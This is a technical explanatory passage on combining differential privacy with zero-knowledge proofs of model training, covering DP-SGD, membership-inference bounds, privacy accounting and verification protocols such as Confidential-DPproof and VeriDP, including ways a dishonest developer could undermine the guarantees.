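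Pr[K(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[K(D₂) ∈ S]

for every set S of possible outputs and every pair of *neighbouring* datasets D₁ and D₂, meaning that one of them equals the other plus at most one extra record. An ε of 0.1 lets the probabilities differ by about 10.5 percent, an ε of 1 by a factor of 2.7, and an ε of 8 by a factor of nearly 3,000. Because S can be any set, the definition covers every attack. For example, S could contain all the models from which a certain program extracts Anna's address.

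A simple way to satisfy the definition is to add noise to a published count. In the lender's case, this is the number of defaults, whose fall from 6,600 to 6,599 exposed a deleted customer. *The Complexity of Differential Privacy* (Vadhan, 2017) describes the Laplace mechanism, which adds to the count a random number z with probability density proportional to e^(−ε|z|). One customer changes the count by at most 1, so the density at any published value changes by at most a factor of e^ε. With ε = 0.1, the noise has an average size of about 10. The lender might publish 6,612 and then 6,594, which would reveal very little about the deleted customer, and the default rate would be off by only about 0.03 percentage points.

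For neural networks the usual method is DP-SGD, a version of gradient descent that limits the length of each record's gradient and adds random noise to every update. It normally uses Gaussian noise, which can't satisfy the inequality exactly because the ratio of probabilities grows without limit for extreme values. *Approximate* differential privacy therefore allows a small extra term:

Pr[K(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[K(D₂) ∈ S] + δ.

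Vadhan interprets δ as an upper bound on the probability of catastrophic failure and wants it to be negligible. An algorithm that published each customer's record in full with probability δ would satisfy this definition even with ε = 0. If δ were 10⁻⁵ and there were 30,000 customers, the chance of publishing at least one record would be 26 percent. DP-SGD doesn't fail this way, but the definition alone allows such failures.

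### Comparing the two definitions

| | Zero knowledge | Differential privacy |
|---|---|---|
| What it protects | The witness behind a public statement | One record's effect on a release |
| What it compares | A real transcript with a simulated one | Outputs on neighbouring datasets |
| Allowed difference | Negligible, such as 2⁻¹²⁸ | A chosen factor e^ε, plus δ |
| What it doesn't limit | Anything the statement reveals | Anything the other records reveal |

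A developer can't make ε as small as the differences that cryptographers allow and still get a useful model. Suppose ε were 2⁻¹²⁸, and the lender replaced its customers one by one with invented people. Each replacement is a removal and an addition, so it changes the probabilities by a factor of at most e^(2ε). After 30,000 replacements the factor would still be practically 1, so the lender would get practically the same models from invented customers as from real ones. Vadhan notes that the definition stops being useful once ε is below 1/n, where n is the number of records.

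Zero knowledge limits the difference between two probabilities, whereas differential privacy's ε limits their ratio. A limit on the difference alone would not protect customers if it were large enough to allow useful training. In an example from Vadhan, an algorithm publishes one randomly chosen record with probability ½. With 30,000 customers, Anna's record appears with a probability of only 1 in 60,000, so replacing it hardly changes the output distribution. Yet half the time, the algorithm publishes somebody's record. A limit on the ratio rules this out, because the probability of publishing Anna's record would be zero if it weren't in the dataset. Zero knowledge can safely use the difference because its limit is far smaller than 1/n.

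### One property without the other

Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a public language model on patient letters and publishes the weights with a perfect zkPoT. One letter contains a patient's telephone number, and the model has memorised it. The proof reveals nothing beyond the weights, but anyone can get the number from the weights.

This training can't be differentially private with a small ε. An attacker gets the number almost every time if the letter is in the data, but could only guess without it, with a success rate of 10⁻¹⁰. Leaving δ aside, the inequality then requires e^ε to be about 10¹⁰, or ε to be about 23.

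A model can also be differentially private when the proof of its training is not zero-knowledge. Suppose a lender trains a model with DP-SGD at ε = 1 and publishes it. To prove that it trained correctly, it sends the regulator every customer record and all the noise, so the regulator can repeat the training. The model is still differentially private, and people who see only the model learn as little about Anna as before, but the regulator now has the whole dataset. Garg and colleagues point out that proving the use of DP-SGD is pointless if the proof exposes the training data.

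### Why a useful model must reveal something

Ideally, a published model would give the same guarantee as a zero-knowledge proof, so that nobody could learn anything about a customer from it. In 1977, Tore Dalenius proposed a similar goal for statistical databases, that access should not let anyone learn something about a person that they couldn't have learned without it. Dwork and Naor prove that no useful database can meet this goal in general.

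They illustrate the problem with a person's height. An attacker knows that Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. That alone reveals little about how tall she is, but if a database then publishes the average height of Lithuanian women, the attacker can calculate her height.

The proof turns this into a general method for passing on secrets. Suppose a lender publishes a model whose weight for income is 0.4138, and nobody could have predicted the last digit. Someone who has seen both the model and the data wants to tell the attacker that Anna's repayment code is 3. They add 8, the last digit of the weight, to get 11, and send only the last digit of that sum, 1. The 1 alone leaves every code equally likely, but an attacker who also has the model can see the 8, work out that the sum was 11, and subtract to get 3.

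Every informative release contains something its readers couldn't have predicted. Dwork and Naor extract a nearly random string from this unpredictable part and use it to hide a secret, as in the example. In the simplest version of the proof, the release needs slightly more than three bits of unpredictability for each bit of the secret. The method still works on a noisy release, because error-correcting codes let the attacker recover the same string from a slightly different copy. So the result also applies to differentially private releases.

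Dwork and Naor concede that this attacker is "arguably contrived", since someone with access to the data has to help. The height example has a more practical consequence. The average reveals Terry Gross's height even if she isn't in the database, so leaving a person out of the data can't prevent such a disclosure. Differential privacy therefore guarantees only that a person's own record makes little difference to what others learn. If a lender's model shows that people with three late payments usually default, it reveals something about anyone with three late payments, customer or not. Differential privacy permits this, and the lender trained the model to find such patterns.

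A zero-knowledge proof avoids the problem because the verifier needs to learn only that the statement is true. The definition of zero knowledge compares real and simulated transcripts only for true statements, so learning that the statement is true doesn't count as a leak. A model, in contrast, is useful only if it contains information from the data.

### Zero-knowledge privacy

*Towards Privacy for Social Networks* (Gehrke, Lui and Pass, 2011) combines the two ideas in a definition called *zero-knowledge privacy*, which is a requirement on data releases, not proofs. The definition uses a simulator that has some information about the dataset, because a release that could be simulated without any would be useless.

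In the main version of the definition, the simulator receives k randomly chosen records from the dataset, with Anna's record blanked out. It must imitate whatever an attacker could compute from the real release, to within a factor of e^ε. With k = 0, the release would have to reveal nothing, which is impossible. With k = n, the simulator receives every record except Anna's, and the definition becomes essentially differential privacy. Values in between give stronger guarantees than differential privacy.

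ε-differential privacy implies ε-zero-knowledge privacy with k = n, and ε-zero-knowledge privacy with any k implies 2ε-differential privacy. The factor of 2 comes from comparing the releases from two datasets through the simulator. If the datasets differ only in Anna's record, blanking it out makes them identical, so the simulator has the same output probabilities for both. Each real release's output probabilities are within a factor of e^ε of the simulator's, so those of the two releases are within a factor of e^(2ε) of each other.

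Gehrke and colleagues use a social network to show what the stronger definition adds. The network consists of groups of 200 friends, and at least 80 percent of each group supports the same party. A differentially private release with ε = 0.1 gives the share of Democrats in every group, with average noise of 5 percentage points. This reveals a group's majority party with a probability of more than 99.8 percent. An attacker who knows who Anna's friends are can therefore guess Anna's party with close to 80 percent accuracy from the friends' answers, even though Anna's own answer barely affects the release.

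If k grows more slowly than n, zero-knowledge privacy rules out this release in large networks. A small random sample will miss some groups, so the simulator can't determine which party those groups support. Gehrke and colleagues admit that the definition can be stricter than necessary. The release would still fail the definition even if the noise were large enough to protect each group of 200 as a whole.

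The extra protection makes the results less accurate. A lender with 30,000 customers could achieve zero-knowledge privacy with k = 173, roughly the square root of 30,000, by drawing 173 customers at random and running a differentially private algorithm on them. If 22 percent of all customers default, sampling alone would typically put the estimated default rate off by about 3 percentage points. A model with this guarantee could contain little beyond what someone could learn from 173 customers, so the guarantee is a poor fit for deep networks that learn from rare examples.

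### Limits on membership inference

Differential privacy directly limits every membership inference attack, including the likelihood-ratio attack. Let S be the set of models for which the attacker decides that Anna's record was in the training data. The probability of S is the attack's true-positive rate (TPR) if the record was there and its false-positive rate (FPR) if it wasn't. The definition therefore gives

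TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ.

With ε = 1, δ = 0 and a false-positive rate of 1 percent, the attack can find at most 2.7 percent of members. The same inequality also applies to the models for which the attacker decides that Anna's record was absent, which for δ = 0 gives

TPR ≤ 1 − e^(−ε) · (1 − FPR).

The smaller of these two limits is the one that counts:

| ε | Highest TPR at 1% FPR | Highest TPR at 0.1% FPR |
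|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 0.11% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.27% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 0.74% |
| 4 | 54.6% | 5.5% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.97% |

With ε = 8, the limit barely restricts attackers except at much lower false-positive rates. At one false positive in a million, for example, an attack could find at most 0.3 percent of members. These figures are worst cases, and a real attack may find far fewer.

An ε of 8 can still prevent other attacks. In the hospital example, an attacker without the letter would have a 1 in 10 billion chance of guessing the ten-digit telephone number. Under differential privacy with ε = 8, training on the letter can raise this chance to at most 3 in 10 million, plus δ. Membership inference is much harder to prevent because the attacker has to guess only one bit.

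An auditor can also use the inequality to check a claimed ε by attacking the model. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, the likelihood-ratio attack found 8.4 percent of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, a ratio of 84. If we ignore sampling error and assume δ is negligible, the training can't have been differentially private with an ε below ln 84, or about 4.4. A weak attack wouldn't prove that ε was small, since a better attack might exist.

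The limit holds even if the attacker knows the weights, all the training settings and every other record. But it protects only one record, not everything about a person. Dwork and Naor show that the factor for a group of c records is e^(cε). If a patient has five letters in the training data and ε is 1, the factor for all five together is e⁵, or about 148.

### Many releases

Privacy losses add up when a developer publishes several results from the same data. If two models use independent noise, the probability of a particular pair is the product of the individual probabilities. One customer's data can change those probabilities by factors of up to e^(ε₁) and e^(ε₂), so it can change the pair's probability by a factor of up to e^(ε₁+ε₂). The Harvard Privacy Tools Project's *Differential Privacy* describes privacy as a matter of "accumulative risk".

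Suppose the lender trains a new model on the same customers every month, each with ε = 1. After two months, an attacker with both models could find up to 7.4 percent of members at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. After four months the limit would be 54.6 percent, and after eight there would be almost no limit. For many releases with a small ε each, more careful accounting gives a total ε that grows roughly with the square root of the number of releases, but with a slightly larger δ.

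The differences between zero-knowledge proofs and their simulations also add up over many proofs, but they are so small that it hardly matters. If each proof can be told apart from a simulation with an advantage of at most 2⁻¹²⁸, a million proofs in a row allow an advantage of only about 2⁻¹⁰⁸.

Only some of the results proved about a model use up more of the privacy budget. Once the lender has published a differentially private model, it can prove a million scores for applicants without increasing ε, because anyone could compute those scores from the model. But the lender has to use the training records again to calculate the mean loss on them, so it has to add noise to that mean and count its ε separately.

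### Combining the two guarantees

A developer that publishes a model with a proof needs a privacy guarantee that covers both together. The model's differential privacy doesn't cover the proof, which may contain other information about the data. But the pair is differentially private against computationally bounded attackers if a simulator can imitate the proof using only the published model and facts that don't depend on the data.

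Let M be the model, Π the proof and a the list of facts, which might include an architecture and a step count fixed in advance. Consider any efficient attacker who examines M and Π and answers yes or no. To compare two neighbouring datasets D and D′, one can proceed in three steps:

1. On D, replace the real proof with Sim(M, a). By zero knowledge, the probability of a yes changes by at most a negligible amount ν.
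2. Replace D with D′. The attacker's answer now depends only on M, a and some coin flips. For any given coin flips, the models that lead to a yes form a set S, so differential privacy limits how much the probability of a yes can change.
3. On D′, replace the simulated proof with the real one, which again changes the probability by at most ν.

Together, these steps give

Pr[yes on D] ≤ e^ε · Pr[yes on D′] + δ + (1 + e^ε) · ν.

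The second step uses *post-processing*, the property that further calculations on a model cannot weaken its differential privacy if they don't go back to the data. Running a simulator is such a calculation. With ε = 8 and ν = 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the last term is about 2⁻⁸⁸, so the proof adds practically nothing to the privacy loss.

The noise from training must be part of the witness. Zero knowledge holds for every witness, so the first and third steps work for whatever noise the training drew. If the developer also keeps the model secret, the simulator needs only *a* as input. The proof alone then satisfies the inequality with ε = 0 and a negligible δ, even if the training wasn't differentially private.

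If the proof is computationally zero-knowledge, the combined guarantee covers only efficient attackers. The model's differential privacy would still hold if someone later broke the proof's cryptography, because it doesn't depend on limits on the attacker's computing power. If the proof is statistically zero-knowledge, the combined guarantee holds against all attackers, with the small extra term added to δ.

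*Computational Differential Privacy* (Mironov, Pandey and colleagues, 2009) gives several definitions of differential privacy against efficient attackers. One is the inequality for neighbouring datasets with a negligible extra term. Another requires that there be a truly differentially private algorithm whose output no efficient attacker can distinguish from the actual algorithm's output. The strictest, formulated for two parties computing on their joint data, requires that a simulator given only the output of a differentially private algorithm can reconstruct everything the attacker sees.

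The argument for the model and its proof follows this strictest definition, with the model as the differentially private output. Mironov and colleagues use ε-differential privacy without δ, so a model trained with a δ of 10⁻⁵ fits only a version of their definition that allows δ. They also prove that the strictest definition implies the other two, but a protocol can satisfy the second without satisfying the strictest.

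Protecting data only against efficient attackers can sometimes make results more accurate. For example, Mironov and colleagues show how two parties can estimate the number of positions where their lists of bits differ, with an error that doesn't grow with the length of the lists. They cite a later result that no protocol with ordinary differential privacy can match this. When a single party holds all the data, as the lender does, researchers long had no example of a task that only the computational definition makes possible.

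*Towards Separating Computational and Statistical Differential Privacy* (Ghazi, Ilango and colleagues, 2023) constructs, under strong cryptographic assumptions, the first task that can be done with computational differential privacy but not with statistical differential privacy. Roughly, the task is to publish a program that accepts the real dataset and rejects every dataset far from it. An attacker with unlimited time could try inputs until the program accepted one, and so learn most of the data, but an efficient attacker can't. Ghazi and colleagues designed the task to separate the two definitions, and it is very different from ordinary model training. For now, the computational definition only lets a developer extend the privacy guarantee to the proof, and the developer can't expect to train with less noise.

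### Facts that depend on the data

The combination fails if the simulator needs a fact that depends on the training data, such as the customers' exact default rate or a learning rate tuned on their data. The lender has to choose such values without using the data, keep them secret, or release them with differential privacy and add the privacy loss to the total.

A regulator acting as the verifier can also learn the privacy noise. Garg and colleagues allow the verifier to supply the training randomness, and if the training draws its noise from that randomness, the regulator can rerun the training on guessed datasets. The model then has no differential privacy against the regulator.

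Revealing the dataset size is a less obvious problem. If the public statement gives the exact number of records as 30,000, removing Anna's changes it to 29,999. An attacker who knows that the lender has 29,999 other customers can tell for certain whether Anna's record is included. The statement "30,000 records" has probability 1 on one dataset and 0 on the other, so the inequality fails for every ε unless δ is 1. A protocol can cause the same problem without stating the size if the trainer publishes one commitment per record, as in Sharma's design.

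This conflict arises because Dwork and Naor, like Mironov and colleagues, call two datasets neighbours if adding or removing one record turns one into the other. Vadhan, like Gehrke and colleagues, instead calls them neighbours if they have the same size and differ in one record. Under this *replace-one* definition, replacing Anna's record with someone else's leaves the number of records at 30,000, so the simulator can receive the exact size and the combination works.

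Anyone who proves a certain ε should state which definition they use. An algorithm with ε = 1 under the add-or-remove definition has an ε of at most 2 under the replace-one definition, because a replacement is a removal followed by an addition. A replace-one guarantee doesn't imply an add-or-remove guarantee, because publishing the exact number of records has an ε of 0 under replace-one but no finite ε under add-or-remove. The definition also changes what the limits on membership inference mean, because under replace-one the false-positive rate refers to models trained with another person's record in place of Anna's, rather than with her record removed.

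A developer that wants the add-or-remove guarantee can pad the dataset to a fixed public maximum, or publish a noisy size and pad to that. For example, the lender could add 100 to the number of customers, add Laplace noise with ε = 0.1, publish the result, and fill the remaining places with dummy records. The published size would be smaller than the number of customers about once in 44,000 times, and the lender would have to include that risk in δ. With an ε of 1 for the model, the total ε would be 1.1.

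## Proving in zero knowledge that training was differentially private

The joint privacy guarantee for a model and its proof holds only if the training was differentially private. A lender that claims ε = 1 may have left out the noise, and nobody can tell by looking at the model. Differential privacy is a property of the distribution of models that training could produce, and the released model is only one draw from it. A published weight of 0.4138, for example, could be 0.41 with a little noise or 0.4138 without any.

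The lender has a motive to cheat, because noise makes the model less accurate. It could also implement the private training incorrectly by accident. *Confidential-DPproof* (Shamsabadi, Tan and colleagues, 2024) warns that private training changes several parts of the usual optimiser and that bugs in those parts are hard to notice. The paper presents the first zero-knowledge protocol for proving that a developer trained a model with DP-SGD.

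### Why attacking the model isn't enough

An auditor who attacks models trained with and without a chosen record can disprove a claimed ε but can't confirm it, because an attack gives only a lower bound on the true ε. Shamsabadi and colleagues cite an audit that measured an ε of 1.6 for training with a theoretical limit of 8. The same measurement could come from a faulty run whose true ε was 20. The auditor needs the intermediate models and some of the data to get closer estimates, or has to train a very large number of models.

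A dishonest developer can defeat such tests. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (Bell, Thudi and colleagues, 2025) describes a training service with a backdoor. The service reserves a few positions in each submitted dataset for a message and a digital signature. If the signature is valid, the service trains without privacy instead of training as promised. An auditor without the signing key can't produce a valid signature, so every test run looks private.

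A prediction service could have a similar backdoor that returns the training data to anyone who sends a correctly signed query. A proof of training would rule out the training backdoor, but to rule out this one, the developer would also have to prove that each answer came from the committed model.

### What the proof checks in DP-SGD

DP-SGD repeats the same few operations T times. In the version that Shamsabadi and colleagues prove, the lender has to do the following:

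1. Draw a batch of about l records at random from the n records in the dataset. The proof must show that the records are in the committed dataset and that the lender didn't pick them.
2. Compute a separate gradient for each record. The proof must show that each gradient depends on only one record and the current weights.
3. Clip each gradient g to a maximum length C by multiplying it by min(1, C/‖g‖). The proof must cover every record, since a single unclipped gradient can break the guarantee.
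4. Add up the clipped gradients, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate, and divide by l. The proof must show that the noise has the right size and that the lender didn't choose it.
5. Subtract the result, times the learning rate, from the weights. The proof must show that the next step starts from these new weights.
6. Calculate ε from the sampling rate l/n, the noise multiplier σ, the number of steps T and the chosen δ. The formula is public, so the auditor can do this itself, but the proof must show that there were exactly T steps.

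Suppose C is 1 and a batch contains two customers with gradients (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4). The first has length 5, so clipping shrinks it to (0.6, 0.8). The second has length 0.5 and stays the same. The sum is (0.9, 1.2). If the noise is (0.8, −0.5), the noisy sum is (1.7, 0.7) and the average is (0.85, 0.35). With a learning rate of 0.1, the weights move by (−0.085, −0.035).

After clipping, removing any one customer changes the sum of the gradients by at most 1, so a fixed amount of noise can hide anyone. Without clipping, hiding a customer whose gradient has length 500 would take 500 times as much noise. If a programmer clipped the batch's average gradient instead of each record's gradient, the weights would look normal but lack this protection.

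### Randomness that neither party controls

The proof also has to cover where the noise came from, because checking the arithmetic isn't enough. Any list of numbers, even all zeros, is a possible draw from a Gaussian distribution, so a lender that picked zeros could truthfully say they were possible noise. *VDDP* (2025), a system for verifying differential privacy across several parties, notes that ordinary soundness is insufficient for mechanisms with many valid outputs.

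Confidential-DPproof therefore has the two parties choose the seed together, as they could for any other proof of training. The lender commits to a random string k, and the auditor replies with a random string r and signs r together with the commitment. The training seed is

s = k ⊕ r,

where ⊕ gives 1 wherever the two strings differ and 0 wherever they agree. If k is 1011 and r is 0110, s is 1101. The lender can't steer the seed because it fixed k first, and the auditor can't work it out without k. The proof shows that the lender used this seed and that the auditor's signature is valid.

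*Robust, Lightweight Locally Differentially Private Histogram Estimation* (2026) gives a general condition for sharing randomness in this way when users add noise to their own data. If both sides choose their shares honestly, it is enough for the output to be independent of the server's share for any fixed input. The seed s meets this condition because k alone makes it uniformly random.

The circuit expands s into all the random numbers that training needs. To get Gaussian noise, it takes two uniform numbers u₁ and u₂ between 0 and 1 and applies the Box–Muller transform,

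z₁ = √(−2 ln u₁) · cos(2πu₂),

z₂ = √(−2 ln u₁) · sin(2πu₂).

For u₁ = 0.5 and u₂ = 0.1, this gives about 0.95 and 0.69. Multiplying each by σC gives the noise for two coordinates.

The lender announces ε and δ in advance. The lender and the auditor then agree on the loss function, learning rate, clipping bound, noise multiplier, batch size and number of steps. The size of the dataset is also public. The auditor never learns the records, the seed or the weights. The proof convinces only the auditor who took part, because the commitments depend on a key that this auditor holds.

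### Accuracy, ε and the figure of 100 hours

Shamsabadi and colleagues tested the protocol on photographs (CIFAR-10) and handwritten digits (MNIST), with δ = 10⁻⁵:

| Dataset | Proving time | Test accuracy | Certified ε |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10 | 4 hours | 80% | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-10 | 25 hours | 88% | 0.28 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 hours | 91% | 0.55 |
| MNIST | 100 hours | 98% | 0.74 |

Later work, including *zkLLMPoT*, cites a figure of about 100 hours for CIFAR-10. The component timings in *Confidential-DPproof* support that figure. The run had 225 steps with 1,024 images each, or 230,400 gradients, which take about 94 hours at 1.46 seconds per gradient, including clipping. Generating the noise for all the steps adds 17 minutes.

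However, the 100 hours cover much less than the training of a deep network. A public network, trained beforehand on unlabelled ImageNet photographs, turned each CIFAR-10 image into 4,096 numbers. The lender trained only a logistic regression on those numbers, and the proof covers only that step. The ε therefore applies to the CIFAR-10 images but not to the ImageNet photographs.

The ε of 0.55 also depends on how training draws its batches. The published settings give about 0.54 under standard accounting, which assumes that each record enters each batch independently and uses the add-or-remove definition of neighbouring datasets. The prototype instead shuffles the dataset and cuts it into batches. Shamsabadi and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't completely match the accounting, and say that independent sampling would add negligible overhead. With shuffling, a record takes part in at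 most five of the 225 steps. If an attacker knew which five, ε would be between 3 and 4. If the shuffle is secret, the true ε probably lies between 0.55 and that range.

They also state their guarantee under the replace-one definition, where an ε of 0.55 could become as much as 1.1, with a slightly larger δ.

### Why the noise has to stay secret

Anyone who knows the noise can subtract it. In the example with two customers, someone who sees the weights before and after the step can work out the noisy sum, (1.7, 0.7). Subtracting the noise, (0.8, −0.5), gives the exact sum, (0.9, 1.2). If they also know the second customer's record, they can subtract its gradient and get (0.6, 0.8), the first customer's clipped gradient. The model is the same as before, but the noise no longer protects that customer from this attacker.

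As long as the noise stays secret, the lender could publish the weights after every step without increasing ε, because standard accounting for DP-SGD already assumes that the attacker sees every update. If only the final weights are public, an attacker who knows the seed can't subtract the noise directly but can still rerun the training on guessed datasets.

An ordinary proof of training can use a public seed, as the public sampling mode of Akgül and colleagues does. In DP-SGD, a public seed would reveal the noise if the noise were also generated from it. Even if the seed revealed only the batches, the privacy gained from secret sampling would be lost, and ε in the CIFAR-10 example would rise to between 3 and 4. The private sampling mode of Akgül and colleagues is therefore the better starting point for differential privacy.

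The seed has to stay secret after the audit as well. The lender can know the noise because it already has the records, but someone who stole the seed ten years later could use it to attack every copy of the published model. The lender should therefore delete k and s once the proof is complete.

Letting the auditor contribute to the seed is harder when there are several auditors. Tan and colleagues point out that retraining with different randomness for each one would take too much computation. Auditors known in advance could each contribute a string to the same seed. To satisfy auditors who come later, the lender could publish its commitment to k and then take r from a public source that releases random numbers at fixed times. Anyone could then check that r was released after the commitment, and the noise would still be secret because k is secret.

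### Newer protocols

*VeriDP* (Abdolmaleki, Asadi and colleagues, 2026) extends these proofs to deep networks. It proves each step separately and merges the proofs recursively, so the final proof is about 4 kilobytes and takes 2 to 5 milliseconds to check. Proving 20 batches took 53 seconds for a network with about 102,000 parameters and 86 minutes for ResNet-18, an image network with 11.2 million. Both runs used a single processor core and had an ε of 2.92. A full training run usually needs far more than 20 batches, and proving time grows with the number of steps.

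VeriDP doesn't need an auditor to be online. The lender commits to k and computes r by hashing the commitment with the details of the step. But a dishonest lender could try thousands of values of k in private and publish only the commitment that led to convenient noise. Abdolmaleki and colleagues suggest publishing the commitment before training and adding outside randomness to the hash. That randomness has to appear after the commitment is published, or the lender can still search for a k that gives convenient noise.

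*VeriDP* also describes the seed inconsistently. The main protocol uses the secret k, but the formal definition and the federated learning version compute the seed only from public values, such as the training ID, the step number and the dataset commitment. Anyone could then recompute the noise, and the protocol also publishes the weights that go into each step. An implementation should therefore use the version with k.

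A proof that training followed one variant of DP-SGD doesn't justify an ε calculated for another, because the variants can need different privacy accounting. Confidential-DPproof adds noise to the sum of the gradients and then divides by the batch size, while the pseudocode in *VeriDP* divides first. With batches of 1,024 and the same σ and C, the noise in VeriDP's average is 1,024 times as large. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026), a corrected privacy analysis, also treats division by the batch size as a separate variant. If batches vary in size, one record can affect the result through the divisor as well as through its gradient.

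For convex models, Bell and colleagues avoid checking every training step. Their method divides the dataset into parts containing a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on of the records, and trains on one part per phase, with 16 phases for 60,000 records. In each phase, the trainer finds weights that nearly minimise the loss on that part, with a penalty for moving far from the previous phase's weights. The penalty limits how much one record can move the minimum. The trainer then only has to prove that the gradient is small and that the right noise was added, however many steps it took to find the weights.

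For MNIST, this means checking 60,000 gradients instead of about 225,000, and the proof took about three hours on a laptop. Bell and colleagues compare this with about 100 hours for Confidential-DPproof, but their test used 784 features per image and the earlier one used 3,969. At the speed they measured, their method would take about 14 hours with 3,969 features, which is still a large improvement. The method doesn't cover deep networks, though a developer could use it to train the last layer of one.

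Other designs give up some of the cryptographic guarantee to reduce the work. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) uses a protected area of an ordinary processor to monitor training on untrusted GPUs. This adds only modest overhead, but the auditor has to trust the processor's manufacturer. In *Harnessing Sparsification in Federated Learning* (2025), servers test whether each other's noise values follow the right distribution. They test the values as a group, so a server might still be able to choose which weight gets which value. *PAC to the Future* (2026) proves a different guarantee, PAC privacy, because its authors consider differential privacy too damaging to accuracy at scale.

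### Earlier runs and other models

A proof for one run doesn't cover the runs that came before it. Suppose a lender trains 50 models with different learning rates, each with ε = 1, and publishes the most accurate. That choice depends on all 50 runs, and simply adding up their ε values gives a total of 50.

Liu and Talwar (2019) found a way to bound the privacy loss of such a search much more tightly. The lender draws the number of runs at random, tries a random setting in each, and publishes only the best result. If each run, including the score used to compare models, is ε-differentially private, the whole search is 3ε-differentially private. Papernot and Steinke later refined the method. To prove it followed this method, the lender would have to prove that it did every run correctly and drew the number of runs at random. Bell and colleagues leave open whether anyone can verify such a search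 efficiently. The lender can avoid the problem by choosing its settings using public data.

Abandoned runs cause a similar problem. A lender could receive r, train a model, dislike the result and ask the auditor for a new r. It could repeat this until it got favourable noise, even though it never chose a seed directly. The auditor should record every r it sends and count each unfinished run against the lender's budget.

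The lender might also train other models on the same customers' data, and the privacy losses would add up. An auditor could keep a running total of ε for each dataset commitment and refuse to certify a model that exceeds a limit. But two hiding commitments to the same records look unrelated, so the lender could start a new total by committing to the dataset again. The auditor would have to require all models to use one registered commitment, or have the lender prove that a new dataset doesn't overlap with the old one. Neither measure would reveal a model that the lender trained and released without telling the auditor.

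### Approximate noise

A circuit can't sample exact Gaussian noise because it stores numbers with limited precision and approximates functions such as the logarithm. Abdolmaleki and colleagues argue that each noise value is only slightly off, so the noise distribution is close to the ideal one and the error adds only a small term to δ.

But a small error in each noise value doesn't guarantee this. Suppose a faulty sampler produced only even multiples of the smallest positive number the circuit can store. Each noise value would be off by at most one unit, but adding an even number never changes whether a sum is odd or even. The noisy gradient would therefore reveal with certainty whether each value in the true gradient was an odd or even number of units, and one record could change that.

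The usual remedy is a *discrete Gaussian*, a distribution defined directly on the numbers the circuit can store. Bell and colleagues use a truncated version. They still have to round the probabilities, but they can bound the effect of the rounding and add that bound to δ.

### Repeated records

DP-SGD limits the influence of each record, and the lender decides what counts as a record. If a customer appears 20 times in the dataset, clipping allows them up to 20 times the intended influence on the gradient sum. The proof would still pass, because the lender ran DP-SGD correctly on the committed data. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a dishonest provider can undermine a Confidential-DPproof certificate in this way.

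Luck and colleagues suggest that each person sign their own record with a separate key. The provider would then prove that every record has a valid signature and that no key appears twice. Someone independent of the provider would have to make sure that each key belongs to a different real person. Luck and colleagues leave an efficient design to future work, along with a proof that it stops more general manipulation of the data.

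When a person has several genuine records, such as a patient with five letters, the hospital can add up the gradients from all five and clip the total to C. It would also have to sample patients instead of letters. The certified ε would then apply to the patient, but the proof would have to show that the hospital grouped the letters correctly. The guarantee still wouldn't cover mentions of a patient in another patient's letters. Shamsabadi and colleagues suggest a further proof that the trainer didn't mix information between records before committing to the data, but their protocol doesn't include one.
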